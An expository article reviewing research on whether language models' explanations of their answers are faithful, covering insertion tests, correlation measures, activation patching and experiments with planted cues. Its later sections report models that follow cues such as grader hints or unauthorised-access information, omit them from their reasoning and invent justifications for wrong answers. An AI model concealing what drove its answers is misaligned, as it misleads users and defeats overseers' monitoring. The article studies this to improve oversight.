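# Testing Language Models' Explanations of Their Own Reasoning by Intervention

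## What a model claims when it explains its answer, and how the claim is tested

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. People use such models to answer questions, sort documents and weigh decisions, and they often want a reason along with the answer. Models readily give one. A *self-explanation* is a model's own statement, in words, of how or why it reached an answer. Users rely on self-explanations to decide whether to trust an answer, and developers read them to find out why a system misbehaved. Eftekharizadeh points out in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) that both uses assume some causal link between the explanation and the computation behind the answer.

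Suppose a model reviews a contract and answers that it is invalid "because nobody has signed it". This explanation contains a claim about the contract, which anyone can check by looking for a signature, and a claim about the model, that the missing signature led to its answer. Experiments on self-explanations test the second claim, which can't be checked by looking at the contract. The model might have given the same answer for a signed copy, for example because of the name of one of the parties. The missing signature would still be a fact and a good legal reason, but it wouldn't have produced the answer.

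### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

Models write self-explanations either before or after the answer, and the order matters because of how they produce text. A model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the model yields one new token, which the system appends to the text before running the model again. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that lets non-experts experiment on a model's internals, states that each run uses only the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the text so far.

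A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. By the time the model reaches the answer, that reasoning has become part of the text it works from. A *post hoc explanation* comes after the answer, usually because somebody has asked for it, and here the answer is part of the text from which the model writes the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, puts the difference in symbols. With x for the input, y for the answer, r for written reasoning and e for an explanation, and with p(a | b) for the probability of writing a given b:

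- Chain of thought: the model draws r from p(r | x), then y from p(y | x, r).
- Post hoc explanation: the model draws y from p(y | x), then e from p(e | x, y).

A post hoc explanation depends partly on the answer itself. The worry is that the model could take the answer as given and write an explanation that fits it. Eftekharizadeh describes such an explanation as the product of a separate, later computation, which might never involve whatever drove the decision.

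Sun warns that even a coherent chain of thought, written before the answer, can be a rationalisation, because the input may already push the model so strongly towards one answer that the reasoning only leads up to it. Conversely, a post hoc explanation can be accurate. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore separate two properties that researchers had conflated. Any self-explanation can have *explanatory* faithfulness, meaning that it reflects how the model made its decision. Only text that precedes the answer can have *causal* faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the text. Experiments that edit the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes test whether the model uses that text, which is a different question from the one examined here.

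### Plausible and faithful

The standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a human reader, and *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. It can be one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents how the program reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

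Faithfulness also does not depend on whether the answer is right. If a model answers wrongly because it misread the question, an explanation that reports the misreading is faithful.

Nobody can look up whether an explanation is faithful. Experts who rate explanations are measuring plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg object that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. Comparing the model's explanation with one a person has written for the same question doesn't test faithfulness either, because the person's text records how a person would reason. That text is especially useless for wrong answers, which also need explaining. Checking whether explanations make users better at their jobs doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation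 marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do well with it, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers.

Anyone who has the model can inspect its internal numbers, but these are not labelled as reasons, and it is not obvious what the model's "reasoning process" is or how to compare it with an English sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be faithful in every respect, since any explanation simplifies, and they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

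Psychologists found the same difficulty in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended words, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause. Outsiders who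 had only read a description of the experiments guessed much the same causes as the participants had reported. Nisbett and Wilson conceded, however, that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The more recent *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found people much better informed about how they weigh the attributes of what they choose. The weights they reported correlated with those that best fitted their choices at 0.57 to 0.86 on average, depending on the study. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking case concerns knowledge of a decision's causes, not introspection on the decision itself. That objection matters little for models, because the causes of the answer are what is in dispute.

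### The basic test

Nisbett and Wilson could test the reasons shoppers gave without observing the shoppers' thinking, because the pattern of choices showed that position mattered. The same method works more cleanly on a language model, because a researcher can ask it the same question twice and change only one thing.

A model gives answer y to input x. The researcher makes a small edit Δ to the input, such as adding a word, and gives the edited input to the model in a new run. The model produces an answer y′ and an explanation e′ of that answer. If y′ differs from y and only the edit changed, then the edit caused the difference. The researcher now knows one cause of y′ without understanding how the model works, and can check whether e′ mentions it. The explanation of the original answer can't be used for this check because the original input did not contain Δ.

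In an invented example, a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the input x is "The film drags and the ending is flat, though the acting is superb." The model answers "negative". When a researcher inserts "French" before "film", the model answers "positive" and explains that the reviewer praises the superb acting. The explanation is true of the review, and most readers would accept it. But the original review contained the same praise when the model answered "negative", so the praise cannot account for the change. The insertion of "French" does, and the explanation doesn't mention it.

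Since the answer may change or not, and the explanation may mention the edit or not, there are four possible outcomes.

| Answer | Explanation e′ | What this shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed (y′ ≠ y) | Mentions Δ | The explanation includes something that made a difference | Whether it describes the role of Δ correctly, and whether its other reasons played any part |
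| Changed (y′ ≠ y) | Does not mention Δ | The explanation omits something without which the answer would have been different; on this point it is unfaithful | Whether the reasons it does give also contributed, and whether the model drew on Δ while writing the explanation without naming it |
| Unchanged (y′ = y) | Mentions Δ | At most, a hint that the explanation credits something idle | Whether Δ made the answer more or less likely without changing it, and whether the mention was meant as a reason at all |
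| Unchanged (y′ = y) | Does not mention Δ | No fault found | Whether the explanation names whatever did produce the answer |

An explanation fails the test only if the edit changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention the edit. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, repeat the caution that failing indicates unfaithfulness but passing does not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the general reason: one counterexample disproves faithfulness, but a proof would have to cover a vast number of inputs, perhaps all of them.

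Siegel, Camburu and colleagues observe that a model could pass this test by repeating its entire input as its "explanation", which would include every edit but tell the reader nothing. An informative explanation has to leave out what did not matter, so the test also needs edits that leave the answer unchanged, to check whether explanations mention edits more often when they changed the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues accordingly treat the explanation as a detector of edits that changed the answer. Its hit rate is the share of those edits it mentions, and its false-alarm rate is the share of the other edits it mentions.

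The choice of denominator can change the score a great deal. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a version of the test to models that also take images, and its score is the share of all edits that don't fail. Edits that leave the answer unchanged cannot fail, so they raise the score. If 100 edits change four answers and the explanations mention none of those four edits, the score is 96%, but it would be 0% if only those four edits were counted.

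An edit can also affect a model without changing its answer. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but the test as described checks only which answer is most probable. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues note that an edit that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% therefore counts as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that tests of this kind suit language models. The same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, so a change from y to y′ may be chance. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change an answer. Edited text may read so oddly that the model refuses to respond. The model may also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training.

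Some of these objections are stronger than others. Researchers can deal with chance by repeating runs, or by making the model always pick its most probable next token. A model that ignores its input will mostly give unchanged answers, which the basic test never counts as failures, so this problem can make the test miss failures but not report false ones. The objection about commas is harder to answer. If a comma changed the answer, then it was a cause, and an explanation that leaves it out is strictly incomplete, but few people would expect an explanation to mention punctuation. How serious a failure is therefore depends on the edit. Leaving out an applicant's religion when explaining a loan decision is a serious omission because any reader would want to know about it, but leaving out a comma usually isn't.

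### Changing the input and changing the activations

The test needs an *intervention*, a deliberate change that can be made in two places. The easier place is the input, where an experimenter may insert an innocuous word or a cue, which is text or a pattern that pushes the model towards a particular answer. Changing the input requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models that the public can reach only through a chat window.

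The other place is inside the model. As Lincroft and colleagues describe it, a model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*, each of which revises them. The numbers for a given token at a given layer are called *activations*. When a layer revises one token's list, it can also draw on the lists for earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, but never on those for later tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using those probabilities.

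Activations are numbers, so a researcher can overwrite them. In *activation patching*, the researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which should lead to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". The researcher runs the model once on each prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activations at one layer and one token with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the copied activations were enough to shift the answer. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information is somewhere else, and the researcher tries another layer or token. Researchers can also trace which internal patterns fed into which others while a model adds two numbers, and compare the result with the model's own description of its method.

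Interventions on activations can also test whether a model's explanation draws on the computation that produced its answer, which no edit to the input can settle. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the activations that led to an answer are the same when the model goes on to write its explanation, and attention can reach back to them. The architecture therefore does not force the conclusion, argued by Herrewijnen and colleagues, that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. But the model may not use those activations. Eftekharizadeh points out that when an explanation omits a known cause, an outside observer cannot tell whether the later computation never drew on that cause or drew on it without naming it. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to change the activations while the model writes the explanation and see whether the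 explanation changes with them.

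## An inserted word that changes the answer

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, automated the basic test so that it can run on thousands of inputs. They called their version the *counterfactual test*. In one of their tasks, a model reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis ("entailment"), rules it out ("contradiction") or leaves it open ("neutral").

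In one case the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Not all men are tall." That is a sensible reason, since the premise doesn't give the man's height. The researchers then changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit." The added word changed the model's answer to "contradiction", which is correct because the man's suit is black, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person," doesn't mention "blue".

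The formal condition is short. Let x be the input and y the model's answer. Inserting W, one word or a few consecutive words, at some place in x gives x′, for which the model produces the answer y′ and the explanation e′. Then e′ is unfaithful if

- y′ ≠ y, and
- no word of W appears in e′, either literally or in other words with the same meaning.

An explanation passes if it contains even one word of W. The automated check compares only the words themselves, so it would wrongly fail an explanation that paraphrased the insertion. To see how often this happened, one researcher read the explanations for 100 test inputs per model, 800 in all, and found no paraphrases.

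### Finding words that change the answer

Many words make no difference to a model's answer, so the test needs a way to find those that do. Atanasova and colleagues used two editors, one random and one trained. The random editor picks four places in the input and tries four random words at each, putting adjectives before nouns and adverbs before verbs. The trained editor is a second language model that learns to fill gaps of one to three tokens in texts, given the first model's answer to each. For the test, the researchers give it a different answer, so that it proposes words likely to produce that answer. It also tries four candidates at each of four places.

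They ran both editors on three datasets that come with explanations written by people:

- e-SNLI consists of premise-hypothesis pairs like the one about the suit.
- CoS-E consists of common-sense questions with three possible answers.
- ComVE consists of pairs of sentences, and the model has to pick the one that violates common sense.

The researchers trained T5-base, a small language model, to answer the questions and write explanations like the human ones. In two of the four versions they built, a single model wrote both the answer and the explanation. In the other two, separate models wrote them, so those explanations were not strictly self-explanations. The four versions scored similarly, with no consistent order. The table gives the range across the four when both editors' insertions count.

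| Dataset | Inputs for which some insertion changed the answer | Of those, inputs whose explanation omitted the insertion | Omissions as a share of all test inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading the last column as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. The test covers only explanations of answers that an insertion has changed, not explanations of the original answers. The figure also depends on how well the editor finds such insertions. They note that trying more places and more words could raise it without any change to the model or its explanations.

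The middle column depends less on the amount of searching, but it does depend on which words are inserted. When random words changed an answer, explanations usually omitted them more often than they omitted the trained editor's words (60% against 46% for one version on e-SNLI). Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the random words were rare in the dataset. If so, some omissions come from a small model's tendency to avoid unusual words, which is a less interesting failure than leaving out a reason people would care about.

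The insertion test also does not check whether the reasons given in an explanation affected the answer. To test this, Atanasova and colleagues built new inputs from the explanations. In one case the model had answered "neutral" to a pair about people outside a building, explaining that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. The researchers turned that reason into a new pair, with the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model answered "entailment", so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original answer. On ComVE this second test found unfaithful explanations for 23–40% of inputs, depending on the version. On e-SNLI it found them for fewer than 10%, but the researchers could build a new input in fewer than half of the e-SNLI cases.

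Newer models' explanations also omit many of the words that change the models' answers. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, ran the insertion test on four open models trained to follow instructions. On average, 54.81% of the post hoc explanations omitted the word that had changed the answer. They then showed each model the five input words that had mattered most to its answer, as estimated from the model's attention, and had it revise its explanation over three rounds. The omission rate fell to 36.02%.

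That may be a gain in faithfulness, but a model can also lower its omission rate by naming more of the input in every explanation, whether or not the words mattered. Wang and Atanasova's rate can't distinguish between these explanations for a lower rate because it leaves out all the insertions that did not change an answer.

### Relating mentions to the size of the effect

An explanation that repeats its whole input always passes the counterfactual test, and the test doesn't count shifts in probability that leave the most probable answer unchanged. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues therefore replaced the omission rate with a correlation. Their *correlational counterfactual test* measures whether explanations mention an insertion more often when it had a larger effect on the answer.

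They measure the effect of an insertion by the *total variation distance* between the model's answer probabilities before and after it. This is half the sum of the absolute changes, and it runs from 0 (nothing moved) to 1 (all the probability moved to other answers). Siegel, Heess and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion weights. The premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and the hypothesis is that an older man is outdoors. Inserting "greyish" before "building" changed the probabilities as follows:

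| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| After | 93.8% | 6.1% | 0.0% |

The changes are 93.6, 93.7 and 0 percentage points, and half their sum gives a distance of about 0.94. The model's new explanation was that the man is sweeping the ground, "which implies he is outdoors". This reads well but doesn't mention "greyish". The model's explanation of its original answer had described the same sweeping as inconclusive, since he might be sweeping inside a building.

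Siegel, Camburu and colleagues then compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation over many insertions. Let I be the distance for each insertion, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. With Ī and M̄ for the averages, and Σ for the sum over all insertions, the score is

r = Σ(I − Ī)(M − M̄) / √[ Σ(I − Ī)² × Σ(M − M̄)² ]

A score of 0 means that mentions have no linear relationship with effects. A positive score means that explanations tend to mention the words that mattered more.

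In this invented example, five insertions have the same effects on models A and B, to keep the comparison simple. Model A's explanations mention only some of the insertions, while model B copies its whole input into every explanation.

| Insertion | Distance I | Answer changed? | Model A mentions it? | Model B mentions it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.40 | yes | no | yes |
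| 3 | 0.10 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.05 | no | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.00 | no | no | yes |

The first test covers only insertions 1 and 2, which changed the answer. Model A's explanations include the inserted word in one case and omit it in the other, so one of the two is unfaithful.

For the correlation, the average distance is 0.25 and model A's average for M is 0.4. The numerator is 0.30. The two sums in the denominator are 0.35 and 1.2, and the square root of their product is about 0.65. The score is 0.30 / 0.65, or about 0.46. If model A had mentioned only insertions 1 and 2, it would have scored 0.93, the best possible result for these distances. A yes-or-no mention can't reflect every difference in distance, so even an ideal explainer usually scores below 1.

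Model B gets a perfect result on the first test, with no unfaithful cases. Its correlation is undefined, because M is 1 every time, so M − M̄ is always 0 and the formula becomes 0/0. Its mentions never vary, so they carry no information about which words mattered. If it drops one of its five mentions at random, the correlation ranges from −0.85 to 0.47 depending on which one it drops, but the five possible values average exactly 0. With so few insertions, a single score can be far off, but a model gains nothing on average from mentioning words indiscriminately.

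Siegel, Heess and colleagues prove the general version. When a model's mentions of inserted words are statistically independent of the words' effects on its answers, it can still get a perfect score on the first test, but at most 0 on the correlation. A model trained to do well on the first test could therefore learn to copy out its input.

### What the correlation found

Siegel, Camburu and colleagues tried both tests on Llama 2, Meta's family of open models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used random insertions, discarding the less sensible ones, and replaced CoS-E with ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options and longer explanations. Meta had not trained these versions to follow instructions, so the prompt included 20 solved examples with human explanations to imitate. The table below shows results for post hoc explanations. Each cell gives the first test's omission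 rate, where lower is better, then the correlation, where higher is better.

| Model | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5%; 0.245 | 30.4%; 0.047 | 81.3%; 0.040 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.4%; 0.227 | 28.6%; 0.055 | 82.0%; 0.036 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.3%; 0.411 | 24.1%; 0.083 | 70.0%; 0.172 |

On the first test, ECQA has the most faithful explanations of the three datasets, but its correlations are close to 0. ECQA explanations tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they contain most inserted words, including those that had no effect. This is a milder form of model B's strategy, and the models probably picked it up from the human explanations in the prompt. On e-SNLI the correlations are clearly above 0, so the explanations carry some information about what mattered.

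Siegel, Camburu and colleagues concede that the test checks an explanation only for the inserted word or its stem, so it misses synonyms and gives full credit to an illogical explanation that contains the word. They also inserted only single adjectives and adverbs, so a high correlation is not evidence about other kinds of influence.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues later found a problem with the correlation. Random insertions seldom change an answer, and on ComVE only 1.4% changed the answer of the 72-billion-weight Qwen model. When changes are this rare, the correlation falls more when an explanation mentions a word that had no effect than when it omits one that mattered, so it favours short explanations.

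Their formula for the simpler case, in which an insertion either changes the answer or doesn't, gives the size of this effect. A model that mentions 90% of the insertions that changed its answer and 10% of the others scores 0.80 if half of all insertions change the answer, but about 0.26 if only one does for every hundred that don't. The model distinguishes the two kinds of insertion equally well in both cases, and its score drops only because fewer insertions change the answer. It is therefore risky to compare correlations across datasets, including those in the table above.

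Their alternative is to prompt a model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length they plot the hit rate (the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention) against the false-alarm rate (the share of other insertions that they mention), and they measure the area under the outline of the plotted points. An area of 0.5 means the mentions carry no information, and 1 means the model can mention every insertion that changed the answer and no others. The score doesn't depend on how often insertions change the answer, and computing it doesn't require answer probabilities, which companies don't always reveal.

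Siegel, Heess and colleagues tested 75 models, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. They computed the area only for models trained to follow instructions, since it depends on asking for explanations of different lengths. Among these models, every measure improved with accuracy on the tasks, and larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family. The researchers are cautious about what this implies for oversight, because in ordinary common-sense tasks like these, the real reason for a correct answer is usually one that people would accept. A model whose real reason would meet with disapproval, for example because it relied on someone's race, might behave quite differently, and the results might then overestimate how faithful it is.

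### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the counterfactual test and related tests don't measure faithfulness. A faithful explanation corresponds to the process inside the model, but these tests only compare some of the model's outputs with others. Parcalabescu and Frank say that such tests measure *self-consistency*, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The computations behind the answer and the explanation might share no weights and still produce texts that agree. They also raise the possibility of a deceptive model whose consistent answers hide what it is doing.

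To support this, they ran eight existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Results varied widely between tests. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%. GPT-2, an old and weak model, scored 0% or 100% on several tests because the edits hardly affected it. Unlike Siegel, Heess and colleagues, they found no trend with model size, but their samples were much smaller and they don't rule one out.

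The disagreement between tests is less damaging than it looks. Four of the eight measure whether a model uses its written reasoning, by altering its chain of thought and checking the effect on its answer. There is no reason to expect their results to match those of a test that checks whether an explanation mentions an inserted word.

The argument about internal processes is stronger, but it applies only to explanations that pass the test. If self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, then an explanation that fails is unfaithful on that point, whatever happens inside the model.

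Separate internal computations also might not make an explanation unfaithful. If the explanation names what produced the answer, it is correct, however the model arrived at it. But with separate computations, there would be little reason to expect the next explanation to be correct too, so passing the test on a few hundred inputs would be weak evidence about other inputs, especially ones of a different kind.

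Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that needs no inserted words. It repeatedly hides parts of the input to estimate how much each input token contributed to the answer and to each token of the explanation. The score compares the two patterns of contributions, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). For post hoc explanations on e-SNLI, the 11 models' average scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. Across models and tasks, CC-SHAP agreed with the counterfactual test more than with any other. Parcalabescu and Frank say that it still measures self-consistency, though they think it comes closer to the model's inner workings.

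*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes a test based on activation patching, whose score takes the model's internal computations into account. The test also avoids giving the model inputs unlike its training text. Among models with 2 to 27 billion weights, those with additional training to behave as people want tended to give more faithful explanations. *Position* (2026) treats faithfulness tests as forms of self-consistency and proposes training models on them.

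### Indirect effects and chance

Atanasova and colleagues also acknowledge that an inserted word might make the model pay attention to *other* words and base its answer on those. In the "greyish" case, for example, the new word may have caused the model to give more weight to the sweeping, which it had previously treated as inconclusive. The explanation would then be right about what the answer was based on and would omit only what made the model change its answer.

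They reply that an explanation should mention the edit anyway, because the edit changed the answer. They also suspect that such indirect effects are rare, particularly when an editor adds words instead of deleting them, but they did not test this. The first point is convincing for most purposes. Someone told that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors would expect the same answer for the original sentence, which also had the man sweeping the ground. But the model was almost certain that the answer there was "neutral".

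Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a changed answer may be due to chance. To measure how much this matters, Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests three times on the same 100 ComVE examples with seven models, and the results of the existing tests varied a lot. The models wrote a new explanation each time, and the verdict can depend on whether that explanation contains a certain word.

Both groups led by Siegel avoided the problem by making the model always pick its most probable next token, so a change in the answer could not be due to random sampling. However, this method tests only one explanation per input. Most chatbots choose among probable tokens at random, so their users might see an explanation that does mention the inserted word.

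Repeated runs would cover this case too, if the researcher also repeats the unedited input. Suppose a model gives its less usual answer in 3 of 100 runs on the original input and in 40 of 100 runs after an insertion. The insertion then accounts for nearly all of the difference, and a faithful explanation should usually mention it. If the figures were 35 and 40, the insertion would have done little, but a researcher who ran each input only once might still see the answer change and judge the explanation unfaithful for not mentioning the insertion. Run-to-run variation is therefore a reason to distrust careless versions of the test, but not a reason to reject the method.

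### Checking the tests on known cases

It would help to try these tests on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by editing what a model treats as true. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they edited one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. In most experiments they made the edit by stating the new fact at the start of the prompt, and in one they changed the model's weights.

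A good test should give the faithful explanation in each pair the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs where a test does this its *diagnosticity*, which would be 0.5 for guessing. They tried seven tests on four kinds of question, using one Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models, both with fewer than 10 billion weights.

In a February 2025 preprint, no test scored above 0.5 on every task with both models. CC-SHAP scores for post hoc explanations ranged from 0.345 to 0.898, and both extremes came from the same task with different models. The counterfactual test with random insertions scored 0.000 every time.

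The counterfactual test scored 0.000 because of ties, not because it always preferred the wrong explanation. A pair counts only if the faithful explanation scores *strictly* higher, and the test only passes or fails each explanation. A sentence about Berlin and one about London are both unlikely to contain a random adjective, so they get the same verdict, and the tie counts as a miss. Other pass-or-fail tests have the same problem. One replaces a model's chain of thought with dots and checks whether the answer changes. Its diagnosticity on the fact-checking questions was 0.008, but it rose to 0.824 when Zaman and Srivastava instead scored how much the probability shifted.

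So the result shows that the counterfactual test can't tell apart two explanations that differ in the fact they cite. This is a limitation because people usually want to know which facts a model relied on. The result doesn't show that the test gives wrong verdicts.

Some of the known cases are also less certain than others. To check whether an edit had worked, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether, under the edited model, the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable as text than the unfaithful one. It was in nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half of the pairs in a task about analogies between capital cities. Scores from the analogy task, including CC-SHAP's two extremes, therefore deserve little weight.

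The abstract of the published version, from November 2025, is more favourable to some of the tests. In it, Zaman and Srivastava report that performance varies across tasks and models, that the test with dots does best overall, and that graded tests generally do better than pass-or-fail ones but can be sensitive to noise. They suggest graded versions of the counterfactual test for future work. They did not include the correlational test among the seven they tried, and it would need changes to fit their set-up, because it gives one score to a whole set of explanations and so can't rank the two in a pair.

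## Cues that change the answer and go unmentioned

Most readers would forgive an explanation for leaving out "greyish", but they would be less forgiving if a model took its answer from a note in the prompt and presented it as its own conclusion. Researchers test for this by planting a cue in the prompt. Unlike a random adjective, a cue points to a particular answer, so they know in advance which answer to look for.

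In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Michael Turpin and colleagues used cues to test the chains of thought of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. One cue was the order of the answer options. The researchers gave the models *few-shot prompts*, which show several solved questions before the one to be answered, and reordered the options in the solved multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always (A). A model that picked up this pattern would lean towards (A) on the new question too, whether or not (A) was right.

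The cues strongly influenced the models' chains of thought, but the models systematically failed to mention them. The shoppers who chose among identical stockings had similarly left out what influenced their choice. When a cue pointed to a wrong answer, the models often wrote reasoning to support that answer. On 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult test tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. On a separate task about social bias, the models gave answers that matched stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotypes.

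*The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, an online essay, describes this result as evidence against a simple picture in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. The evidence is indirect because Turpin and colleagues did not edit the reasoning. The models often wrote new reasoning to go with the new answer, so the cue may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer.

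### Six kinds of cue, two reasoning models

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually train these models with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many outputs and the training favours those that earn a reward. Reasoning models rely on written reasoning more than GPT-3.5 did, so their chains of thought might describe their reasons better. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether they do, using its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and published the results as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

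The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. There were six kinds of cue. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later reused them under these names:

- Sycophancy: the prompt reports that an expert, such as a Stanford professor, favours a certain answer.
- Consistency: the prompt claims that the model itself gave this answer in an earlier conversation.
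- Visual pattern: the layout marks the answer, for example by always putting it in the same position.
- Metadata: tags that look like data about the question contain an answer key.
- Grader hacking: the prompt reveals which answer an automated grader will accept.
- Unethical information: the prompt presents the answer as the product of unauthorised access to a system.

The researcher asks each question once without the cue and once with it. By Young's rule, the cue has changed the answer only if the model switches to the option the cue pointed to. If it switches to some other option, the cue probably wasn't the reason. The *acknowledgment rate* is the share of these changed answers whose explanation cites the cue as a factor.

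Across the six kinds of cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For a group of more worrying cues, which included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the cue were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The models also tended to mention cues less often on harder questions.

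Anthropic then tested whether more reinforcement learning would raise the acknowledgment rate. It trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct results, on the theory that a model relying more on its reasoning will also reveal more in it. The rate rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on the other, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA despite much more training.

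In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers on more than 99% of the prompts, but in more than half of the training set-ups they mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. They often made up arguments for the wrong answer. In one example, a question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, and a cue points to fish. The model argues at length that fish is correct and never mentions the cue.

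Anthropic concluded that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". The word "hide" goes further than the evidence, which shows that the models left something out but not why. In the last experiment, the reward depended only on the answer, so nothing in the training favoured mentioning the cue. Anthropic acknowledges that it used quiz questions with artificial cues and tested models from only two companies. It also notes that the questions were easy enough that the models didn't need to reason in writing, and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid revealing what it relied on.

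The type of reward used in training may also affect whether a model mentions a cue. *CRoS* (2026) describes training with a reward meant to make the answer depend more closely on the written reasoning. In one example, a cue led all seven models compared to change the next number in a sequence from 1, the correct answer, to 0, the cued one. The model trained with the new reward wrote that the next number should be 0 "to match the provided answer". Models trained with rewards for correct results often defended the cued answer as if they had worked it out. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the new reward helps.

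### Answers that would have changed anyway

A model's answers vary from run to run, so some answers that switch to the cued option would have switched without the cue. The cue did not influence these answers, so counting their explanations as failures to acknowledge it makes the acknowledgment rate too low.

To see how to correct for this, suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions with four options each. On every question, the cue points to an option other than the model's original answer, leaving two other options. With the cue added, 40 answers change to the cued option, 10 change to one of the other two, and 50 stay the same.

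Nothing pushed the model towards the two leftover options, so those 10 changes probably happened by chance, about 5 per option. If chance changes are equally likely to land on the cued option, about 5 of the 40 changes there also happened by chance, and the cue caused about 35. If 12 of the 40 explanations mention the cue, the raw mention rate is 12/40, or 30%, and the corrected rate is 12/35, or about 34%.

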